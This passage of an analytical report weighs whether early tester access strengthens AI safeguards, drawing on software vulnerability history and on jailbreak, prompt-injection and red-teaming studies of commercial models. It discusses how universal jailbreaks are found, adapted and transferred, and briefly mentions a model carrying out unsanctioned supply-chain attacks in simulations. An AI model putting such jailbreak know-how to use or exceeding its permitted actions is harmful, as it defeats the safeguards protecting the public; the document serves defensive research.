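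Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to unfamiliarity. Attackers have to learn a new system before they can break it, and what they learn makes the second flaw easier to find. Old code offers some support for this. Of the first flaws found after a release, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had previously gone unnoticed and can't have been very easy to find. When the first flaw was in new code, the ratio was almost twice as high as when it was in old code, which attackers had had longer to study. Access to the source code did not come with a shorter quiet period. The median was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed ones.

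Another possible explanation is that other attackers learn from a first discovery that the product is weak and worth their time, so later flaws are found faster because more people are looking. The dates are also those of public reports, so an attacker may have been using a flaw during a period with no reports.

If the familiarity explanation is right, part of the quiet period can pass during early access, before the system launches. A month's preview would take up more than a quarter of the median 110 days. A month is also long enough to build a working exploit, which took the private group in the RAND study a median of 22 days after it found a usable flaw. Honest testers learn the system during the same month, but the developer benefits from that only if they report what they find.

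A preview helps attackers less when they already know the system. About a fifth of the carried-over flaws in the study were public before the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues allowed for these, the median quiet period fell from 110 days to 83 and the ratio fell to 1.0, so on that measure the honeymoon disappeared. An AI developer that reuses last year's classifiers has probably lost much of its quiet period already, so it risks less by showing them early than a developer with an entirely new kind of safeguard.

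### Microsoft pays for flaws in a preview

A tester can find a flaw during a preview and not report it. Microsoft faced this problem with Internet Explorer. In the early 2010s, security firms known as brokers bought flaws from independent researchers and used the information for defence, but many would not pay for flaws in unfinished software. Some researchers therefore held on to what they found until the final version was ready, as Katie Moussouris, a senior security strategist at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013).

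In Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013), Moussouris wrote that researchers were holding back more flaws while they waited for buyers, typically until after Microsoft had finished the code. According to eWeek, three years earlier researchers had directly reported more than 90% of the flaws that Microsoft fixed, but Moussouris said that this was no longer true. Microsoft was getting the drawbacks of a public preview without many of the benefits, because outsiders weren't telling the company about the weaknesses they found in the browser.

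In June 2013 Microsoft offered up to $11,000 for each critical flaw in the preview of Internet Explorer 11, but only during the first 30 days. It chose a time when hardly anyone else was buying flaws, so fairly small payments could be enough without outbidding criminals. Microsoft's *New bounty programs one week in* (2013) noted that some of the first entries came from people who had previously reported flaws only through brokers, after previews had ended. Within two weeks, the new bounty and two others launched alongside it had together brought in more reports than Microsoft normally received in a month.

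In October, Microsoft's *Bounty News Update* (2013) gave a rough comparison of flaw reports with and without a bounty. In the first 30 days of the Internet Explorer 10 preview, which had no bounty, nobody reported a flaw serious enough for a security bulletin. In the same period for version 11, several reports qualified for payment. bit-tech's *Microsoft announces first bug bounty payouts* reported that six researchers were paid just over $28,000 for 15 flaws, an average of less than $2,000 per flaw.

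The evidence that researchers were hoarding flaws is good, since Microsoft had no obvious reason to invent a problem with its own previews. The evidence on the effect of the payments is weaker, because it comes from two versions of one browser and the bounty was heavily publicized. Microsoft also couldn't tell which flaws people would otherwise have held back and which they looked for only because it was paying. It gained in both cases, because it could fix the flaws before most customers had the browser. But the bounty drew people who wanted to sell flaws to a defender, and it gave no indication of how many others were studying the preview for flaws to use in attacks.

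### An election system on trial

The District of Columbia planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in the November 2010 election. Shortly before real voting was due to open, the elections board held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the system. A team from the University of Michigan accepted and described its attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012). Within 48 hours of the site going live, the team had almost complete control of the election server. They changed every vote and could work out how nearly every voter had voted.

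Officials took almost two business days to notice the intrusion, and they noticed only because the team had left a deliberate clue. The team had made the page that thanked people for voting play the University of Michigan's fight song, and somebody on a mailing list asked what the tune was. The intrusion detection system had recorded nothing useful. The board stopped the trial five days early and gave up its plan for online ballot return that November.

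This is a very clear benefit of early exposure, but a hostile team could have got just as far. On the test server, the Michigan team found a 937-page file of letters to real voters, containing their login details for the real election. That election was only days away, and the board could not have mailed new details in time. The team also got into network equipment that the city intended to use for real election traffic, where an intruder could have left a hidden way back in. Attackers who kept quiet could have come away from the trial with what they needed to break into the real vote. The board had made this risk much worse by leaving real data on a test system.

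The outcome also depended heavily on one team. The server's logs contained only a few simple attack attempts by other testers. Wolchok and colleagues suggest that the board discouraged participation by announcing the start date only three days ahead and leaving testers' legal protection unclear. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, the trial might well have ended without a serious finding, and many people would have taken this as a sign that the system was secure. Testers usually have less money and weaker motives than real attackers, so their failure to break in is weak evidence of security. The trial was also due to end three days before real voting opened, which would have left officials little time to deal with a less dramatic result.

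### A signature scheme withdrawn before use

Cryptographers expose their designs for much longer, publishing each proposed scheme in full and letting anyone attack it for years before governments and companies adopt it. HAWK, which was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced an attack on 28 July 2026 that effectively halved its key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

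Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore cuts the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion, from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

No organisation had deployed HAWK when the attack appeared, so none had to replace it. If the attack had appeared a few years after adoption, every organisation using the scheme would have had to change its software, and some would have been slow to do so. Open review had also given hostile governments two years to study the design. One of them may have found the same attack and kept it for later, though HAWK's withdrawal made any such secret useless. But specialists had reviewed the design for two years without finding a weakness that a new kind of attacker found in two and a half days of work. A long period of exposure is therefore reassuring only about the methods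 of attack that people have tried.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison between software and AI is weakest on fixes. The main hole in the Washington voting system came from a small mistake in one line of code, and correcting that line would have removed it. A jailbreak rarely comes from a single line that developers can correct, and close variants may still work after a fix, so each jailbreak a tester reports may improve security less than a report of a software flaw would.

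The rediscovery rates need adjusting for the same reason. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two people found the same bug, but an attacker trying to get past a classifier doesn't need the exact jailbreak that a tester found, since a close relative will do. Attackers are presumably more likely to find something in the same family than an exact match, perhaps much more likely. AI developers could use their own bounties to study this difference if they recorded near-duplicates as carefully as Chrome's developers record duplicates.

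Microsoft's experience with paying testers probably applies better to AI safeguards, because it depends on testers' incentives and hardly on the technology. Even a well-meaning tester has a reason to wait if they can sell or publish a jailbreak for more after launch. The quiet period should also carry over, at least for new kinds of safeguard, although nobody has measured it for jailbreaks across anywhere near 700 releases.

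Early exposure can also help when no fix exists. The elections board and HAWK's designers both gained by withdrawing something before people relied on it. An AI developer that learns of a serious weakness before launch can delay the model, release it to fewer people or block a whole subject until the safeguards improve. Any of these steps can protect users from jailbreaks that a dishonest tester has kept secret, while a patch for the reported jailbreaks may not. The same steps are far more disruptive after launch, because customers have built the model into their work. To benefit, a developer has to start testing early enough to act on a bad result and be willing to miss the launch date.

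## Experiments on learning from attacks and on attacks that carry over

Early access helps most if fixing one reported attack also blocks similar ones, and does the most harm if attacks prepared on one version of a model still work on the next. Researchers can measure both effects more easily than the honesty of testers, because they can attack a model, change it and attack it again.

### Learning from a single example

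*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a defence improves after its owner sees one example of an attack. The researchers used three language models that are now old, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier to screen incoming requests. For each of six known jailbreaking strategies, they had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations of a single successful example, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless conversations.

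Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of each strategy, which Peng and colleagues had prepared and kept out of the training data. An attack that used to work 60% of the time would work about 0.25% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. Much of the improvement came from the imitations, since the average success rate after retraining was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, so the improvement did not come simply from blocking more of everything.

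This is encouraging for early access, because a developer doesn't need testers to find every variant of a strategy if one honest report is enough to block most of them. But the "unfamiliar" attacks in this experiment were all variants of strategies already in the training data, and a completely new strategy is a harder test. According to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), existing classifiers blocked as little as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds missing from their training. A classifier designed to detect unfamiliar attacks and retrain on them blocked all of them after a median of two updates, but it could learn a new kind of attack only after someone had used it.

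Peng and colleagues were mainly thinking of attacks that developers detect after launch. This slightly weakens the case for early access, because a developer that can learn from one example can also do so once the public has the model. Early access then mainly prevents the damage done between launch and the first successful repair. That damage may be small when harm takes a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to notice. But it may be very large when a few answers are enough to cause harm, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases. The argument for finding attacks before launch is therefore strongest for the most dangerous kinds of information.

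### Zero success on a known attack

OpenAI went through a similar cycle of attack and repair with GPT-5.6. It took the best universal jailbreak from its 700,000-hour automated search on the model and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which an attacker has to keep getting past the safeguards over hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

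The repair was useful, because anyone who finds the same jailbreak should now get little from it. But OpenAI knew the attack when it made the changes and would presumably have kept working until the rate was close to zero, so the 0% result doesn't show whether the changes blocked one wording or a whole class of attacks. To find out, a developer could test variants it had not used in the repair, as Peng and colleagues did. Better still, it could repeat the whole search on the repaired safeguards and report the success rate of the best remaining attack. OpenAI wrote that the rate fell to 0% "for this attack", and UK AISI's testers still found other attacks.

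The known attack's success rate is also somewhat uncertain. If the attack failed on all of 300 independent tasks, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing it on more tasks would narrow that range but would not measure how well untried attacks work.

Other results in OpenAI's system card loosely fit this pattern. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. On a test of known prompt injections involving search and other tools, scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 1. On a jailbreak test in which the attacker adapts during the conversation, Sol without its outer safeguards did about as well as its recent predecessors. The two tests involve different kinds of attack, so adaptation may not fully explain the contrast.

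### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences were first reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist known attacks, a standard fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while tuned attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The paper also tested four filters, which do much the same job as a developer's classifiers. Tuned attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

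These results do not necessarily contradict those of Peng and colleagues, because the two teams tested different attackers. Peng and colleagues generated their test attacks before the classifier changed and did not revise them afterwards. Retraining can therefore stop people who reuse or slightly alter a known attack but still fail against people who develop new attacks against the retrained version. Nasr and colleagues also used large amounts of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. Some of the defences may have made attacks take much more effort without stopping them.

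Recent commercial models appear to have the same gap. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Against Claude Opus 4.8, fixed disguises from earlier research worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts. Attacks that another AI revised in response to the model's answers worked on 8.52% of the requests. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 0.04% and 5.02%. Each adaptive attempt could involve several prompts, so the comparison exaggerates the difference per prompt. However, successful adaptive attacks usually needed only one or two revisions.

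Early access is weak if developers repair the reported attacks and then launch without letting testers attack the repaired version. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks soon failed. The method that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks against the current version throughout training. Several rounds of testing and repair before launch would do the same thing more slowly, but a short preview may not leave enough time for them.

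Nasr and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a developer could rely on automated attackers instead of outsiders. They organised a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because it pools all the participants' efforts. Automated attackers have also improved since 2025. OpenAI has trained GPT-Red, which discovers new strategies by playing against defending models, though so far it is strongest at prompt injection.

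In the experiments on filters, the automated attacks had a form of inside access because they received the filters' confidence scores, which are similar to the live classifier scores that some government testers see. Nasr and colleagues also tested a different defence, against which attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about its design and 95% of the time when they knew it completely. That defence was already weak against uninformed attackers. Knowing the design could make a much bigger difference against a safeguard that stops nearly all of them.

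### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who prepares early also needs the attack to transfer. The largest test of transfer came from a public contest run in March and April 2025 by Gray Swan, the security firm that later helped test Fable 5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email or databases to carry out tasks. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

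Zou and colleagues then tried attacks designed for one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A collection of 4,700 successful attacks also worked well on two models that were not in the contest. With one try at each prohibited behaviour, attacks from the collection produced between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they produced nearly all of them on most models.

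OpenAI's o3 model joined the contest after participants had spent weeks practising on other models, a situation similar to a launch at which attackers arrive prepared. Zou and colleagues warn that o3's late entry may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because of this practice. But o3 was the only late arrival, so nobody can tell how much of its rate was due to preparation.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest that collected 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people. The researchers reran 2,679 of them on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker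 model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Practicing on a weak public model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong new one. An attacker would do better to practice on the strongest model available, which before a launch is often the developer's previous flagship. The same pattern adds a risk to early access that the simple model leaves out. An attack that leaks from the preview of an unusually resistant model may also work on other companies' models, and their developers may not hear about it.

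Both contests probably somewhat overstate how well attacks transfer between models, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another. The contests also focused on agents breaking rules, often through prompt injection, and much less on people seeking help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, so transfer rates could be quite different for the jailbreaks that worry developers most.

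### Old attacks on new versions

Most evidence suggests that attacks work much less often on later versions of the same model. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, the collected attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, against 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so a low rate on a new version is partly due to attacks that were never reliable.

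*JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar decline for 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within one family. Some smaller models also had low rates because they couldn't follow complicated instructions well enough to produce anything harmful, so a low rate is not always due to better safeguards. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), an attack tested in May 2026 was much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol after model updates and disclosure, but still partly worked.

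The security company 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanning product, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model as soon as it is released. Hall (2026) reports in the company's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against its successor, Opus 4.8, but only 11 against Fable 5.

The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or the test for success, so readers cannot convert the counts into rates. 0DIN also sells scanning tools, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that old jailbreaks still matter. A fall from 91 to about 11 would still be large, and 0DIN has little reason to exaggerate it.

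Part of the fall may have come from blocking more requests. In Franco's tests, the most effective adaptive attack got a response from Opus 4.8 in 91.0% of attempts but from Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among the attempts that got a response, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 was safer against this attack mainly because it declined to answer more often. If the same is true of 0DIN's jailbreaks, some of them might work again once Anthropic blocks fewer requests.

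Franco's results for the next version suggest that safeguards don't always keep improving. On the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco had to use a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. The rate rose much more steeply for attacks that made a single attempt without feedback, from 0.42% to 7.63%. These were new attacks, not replays of old ones, so the results don't measure whether attacks carry over. But the three models were weak in largely different places, which suggests that what attackers and developers learn from one version may be a poor guide to the next.

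### How much a near-identical version helps

Commercial models differ in so many ways that these comparisons can't show why an attack stops working. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences by comparing 150 small models. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then train it further, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues repeated one or both of these stages, changing only chance details such as the order of the examples, and also tried different pretraining data. They counted an attack as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten.

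| What differed between the two models | Reliable attacks that stayed reliable | Success of the strongest tenth of attacks, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Later training only | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and data | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The two measures differ so much partly because the first is strict. An attack that falls from 95% success to 85% no longer counts as reliable, but it is still almost as useful to an attacker.

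A preview of the launch model is like the first row, since the developer may still adjust the later training but is very unlikely to repeat the pretraining. An older public model is more like the other rows. Practising on the preview raises the share of attacks that carry over by about 14 percentage points on the strict measure, but only about six on the lenient one. An attacker can also use the preview to learn which approach to try first. The most effective of 91 attack templates remained the most effective in 67% of comparisons when only the later training had changed, but in 27% after a new pretraining run.

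These figures probably understate the advantage of a preview in practice. The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and no separate classifiers. They also received nearly identical safety training, whereas a developer usually changes its safety training and classifiers between generations. Larger changes should make attacks prepared on an older model less likely to work on the new one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong an attack is on the first model and how similar the two models' internal representations are.

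### What a preview adds to models already public

When attacks transfer well between models, an attack prepared during a preview is likely to still work at launch, which strengthens the case against early access. But attackers can also prepare on models that are already public, so withholding the new one achieves less.

Suppose an attacker has 20 methods that work on last year's model. If the developer has barely changed its safeguards, perhaps 15 still work on the new one. A preview could show the attacker which five had failed and give them time to try to replace those, but the attacker would have been dangerous on launch day without it. If the developer has built new safeguards, perhaps only two methods still work. A preview could then let the attacker go from two working methods to 20, minus any the developer fixes before launch. These numbers are invented, but the drop in 0DIN's counts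 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests the second case can be realistic.

The benefits of early access also depend on how new the safeguards are. If attacks carry over easily from older models, the developer can collect many of them without showing anyone the new model. It can study attacks on its public models or fit an older model with the new safeguards, as Anthropic did for the public part of the Gray Swan contest. When the safeguards are of a new kind, those sources are less useful and the developer needs people to attack the actual system. Early access can therefore do both more good and more harm than it would with familiar safeguards, and the choice of testers matters more.

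Retraining of the kind that Peng and colleagues tested may also block an attack that a dishonest tester has kept secret, if an honest tester reports a similar one. This requires two people to find related attacks, and the follow-up contest provides a little evidence on how often that happens. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of them, every attack came from a single participant. The largest group covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, and none of the other 463 participants submitted anything close enough to join it. The attacks were grouped by similar wording, so others may have had the same idea and expressed it differently, and five groups are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, if the most broadly useful attacks are often found by only one person, a developer can't count on an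 honest tester to report what a dishonest one has kept secret.

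## Testing by government institutes and contracted experts

Early access is most likely to make safeguards more secure when the testers are government institutes and contracted firms, because they usually get the most access and have strong reasons to report what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of such testing on 12 September 2025, and their later system cards add results from 2026.

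### A redesign at Anthropic

UK AISI and US CAISI attacked several early versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The arrangement began as consultation and grew into ongoing access at different stages of development, with daily contact at critical times.

Anthropic describes the flaws in outline. One kind of prompt injection got past the early classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched it. It responded to disguised requests by improving its detection of disguised content in general, and to attacks tailored to its particular defences by making narrower adjustments. The testers also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

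The most useful finding was a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of training its classifiers on that one example. This kind of repair can also remove related flaws that a dishonest tester has kept secret.

This is good evidence that expert testers can prompt a redesign, but weaker evidence that they needed early access to do it. The testers found some flaws before deployment and others afterwards, and Anthropic does not say when they found this one. It also gives no attack success rates before and after the redesign, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the new system was to beat.

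### Weekly rounds at OpenAI

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could examine particular parts of the system.

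UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation, so better classifiers would not have fixed them. The testers found these flaws by attacking the complete product and might have missed them if they had tested only the model.

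According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed at the end of the period, but finding one required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. The testers were exempt from account bans, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding a jailbreak.

If developing a jailbreak set off 300 flags and OpenAI banned an account after 30 (both numbers are invented), an attacker would need ten accounts and would have to stop OpenAI from linking them. The protection therefore depends partly on how easily attackers can replace a banned account, which testers could not measure because they were exempt from bans.

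UK AISI was in a good position to judge the change because it had attacked successive versions for months. Its testers were also learning, so the work should have become easier if the safeguards had stayed the same, which makes their judgement more persuasive. But the public knows of that judgement only through OpenAI, which did not publish the hours spent or the success rate for each round. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' accounts and adds no measurements.

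### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI also used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system fitted together. It then attacked the released product and found two previously unreported flaws. Under certain conditions, these flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for a user's session and impersonate that user on websites where they had logged in.

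At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections blocked their use. It later found that an attacker could combine them with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Early access did not protect users from these flaws before launch, because CAISI had not yet found them. But it gave the team a head start in understanding the product, which presumably led them to find the flaws sooner. Clark and colleagues' explanation of the quiet period after a release suggests that a malicious tester could have gained the same head start.

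The quick repair is probably not typical of jailbreaks. The attack depended on conventional software flaws, which programmers can often find and fix. OpenAI could stop the attack by blocking one of its steps, without removing every way of misleading the agent.

### New jailbreaks in every round

In 2026, OpenAI had both government institutes and contracted experts test GPT-5.6. The four private firms it hired combined human experts with automated methods. OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards as the firms' reports came in, and dealt with all of their findings before launch.

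UK AISI's results were much less reassuring. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, and some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking. This weakens the protection that OpenAI expects from the length of a serious cyberattack, since an attacker with one jailbreak that works throughout a long task doesn't need to find dozens.

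Each round tested OpenAI's earlier repairs to some extent, since UK AISI was attacking the changed system. But OpenAI reports no round in which the institute failed to break the safeguards, and no round by the institute on the final repairs before launch. OpenAI also relied on the other layers when it decided to release the model. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it planned to continue testing after launch.

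The repairs may still have made attacks more time-consuming. If UK AISI needed two hours in the first round and ten in the last, early access was useful even though the testers succeeded both times. If UK AISI needed three hours in every round, the repairs did little against a tester of that skill. OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks often took hours to develop, which fits either case. Publishing the time spent in each round would reveal much more about the repairs without helping attackers.

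OpenAI could also have learned a lot from the overlap between the teams' findings. Five outside groups attacked the same system over roughly the same period, which is close to the arrangement Geer proposed for estimating how many flaws remain. OpenAI has not published the overlap or the number of jailbreaks each group found, so readers cannot make the estimate. UK AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that many remained.

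### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measure of progress comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025. It compares tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the later one. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack on the later system.

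The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a generous reading of a comparison between two systems. The expert found and applied an already public flaw in the earlier system, so the ten minutes exclude the work of discovering it. The later system required the expert to develop a new attack. Some of the 40-fold difference therefore reflects the lack of a ready-made method, which is a real improvement for the public but does not mean that inventing a new jailbreak had become 40 times harder.

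Progress also varied widely by subject. In a talk on the same kind of testing, Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

| Safeguards tested | Expert time to a universal or similarly broad jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two systems | About 10 minutes, using a known flaw |
| Biological misuse, system released six months later | More than 7 hours |
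| Biological misuse, the model in Davies's talk | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful topics, the same model | About 10 minutes |
| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 in 2026 | Often within hours |

These times come from different systems and possibly from testers with different access, so the table does not show a steady trend. It does suggest that safeguards take longest to break in the areas where developers have worked hardest. UK AISI draws the same conclusion from its wider testing. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but some recent systems could be broken with basic public methods, while others took specialists many hours.

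More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from the Gray Swan agent contest, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to companies' effort, including extra layers of safeguards and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Outside testing is part of that effort, but companies that invite testers also tend to spend more on the rest of it, so UK AISI's comparison cannot isolate the effect of outside testing.

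### Newer results from 2026

OpenAI judged its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to be its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organisations tested the model's safeguards and found no qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies prohibit and left the model capable enough to perform the relevant task.

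This is a better result than GPT-5.6's, but the two tests differed in several ways. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions only feedback on which stages of the system had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own staff had more access, including to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI added further protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing those protections when it published the card.

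The card's section on jailbreak testing also reports no attempt by UK AISI, which had jailbroken GPT-5.6 in every round. UK AISI did examine Astra before its release, but its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with the cyber classifiers turned off, because the institute wanted to see what the model would attempt by itself. The tests in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also ran without cyber safeguards, so neither study measures how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak.

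OpenAI's retesting of old attacks gives better evidence of whether repairs last. OpenAI reran cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, along with systematic variations on established attacks. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is broader evidence than the 0% result for GPT-5.6, which covered only one known jailbreak. It also suggests that a report from an early tester can help protect later models, because the developer can keep the reported attack as a permanent test.

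The repairs don't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI also trained Astra itself to resist jailbreaks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes in the system card that it designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it.

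An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested the biological safeguards with a fixed set of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

Anthropic's contractors also reported few successes against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline queries.

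Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy permitted the help the model had given in all of them. In four of the sessions, the testers produced a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could give comparable help by themselves. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging safeguards it had built, and another reviewer might have counted some of these sessions as partial failures.

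The contractors' results also contrast with Franco's, in which automated attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Franco used a broad set of harmful requests and judged the text of the answers, while Trajectory Labs required a working exploit. A model can do well on Trajectory Labs' test and still give answers that fail Franco's.

### How much inside access helps

Anthropic and OpenAI both believe that inside access makes testers faster. Anthropic found that documents about its safeguards helped testers concentrate on promising areas, and that live classifier scores helped them refine their attacks. OpenAI says its testers could probe likely weak points far more systematically than through the ordinary product. UK AISI also says that access to non-public tools and safeguard details helped its testing.

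Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster the testers became. The closest experiment, by Nasr and colleagues, used an already weak defence and did not compare hours of work.

How alarming a tester's discovery is depends heavily on how much inside access sped up the work. Suppose a tester with such access finds a universal jailbreak in five hours. If the access made the work three times as fast, an equally skilled outsider would need 15 hours, or about two working days. Many attackers can spare that much time, so the flaw is urgent. If the access made the work 100 times as fast, the outsider would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and would face a much greater risk of being banned along the way. The jailbreak would still be worth blocking, but it would be far less alarming.

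The same uncertainty affects the potential harm, because a large speed advantage would help dishonest testers as well as honest ones. If live scores and policy documents save an attacker only a few hours, a leak would do limited damage. If they save months, the developer has to protect them almost as carefully as a finished jailbreak.

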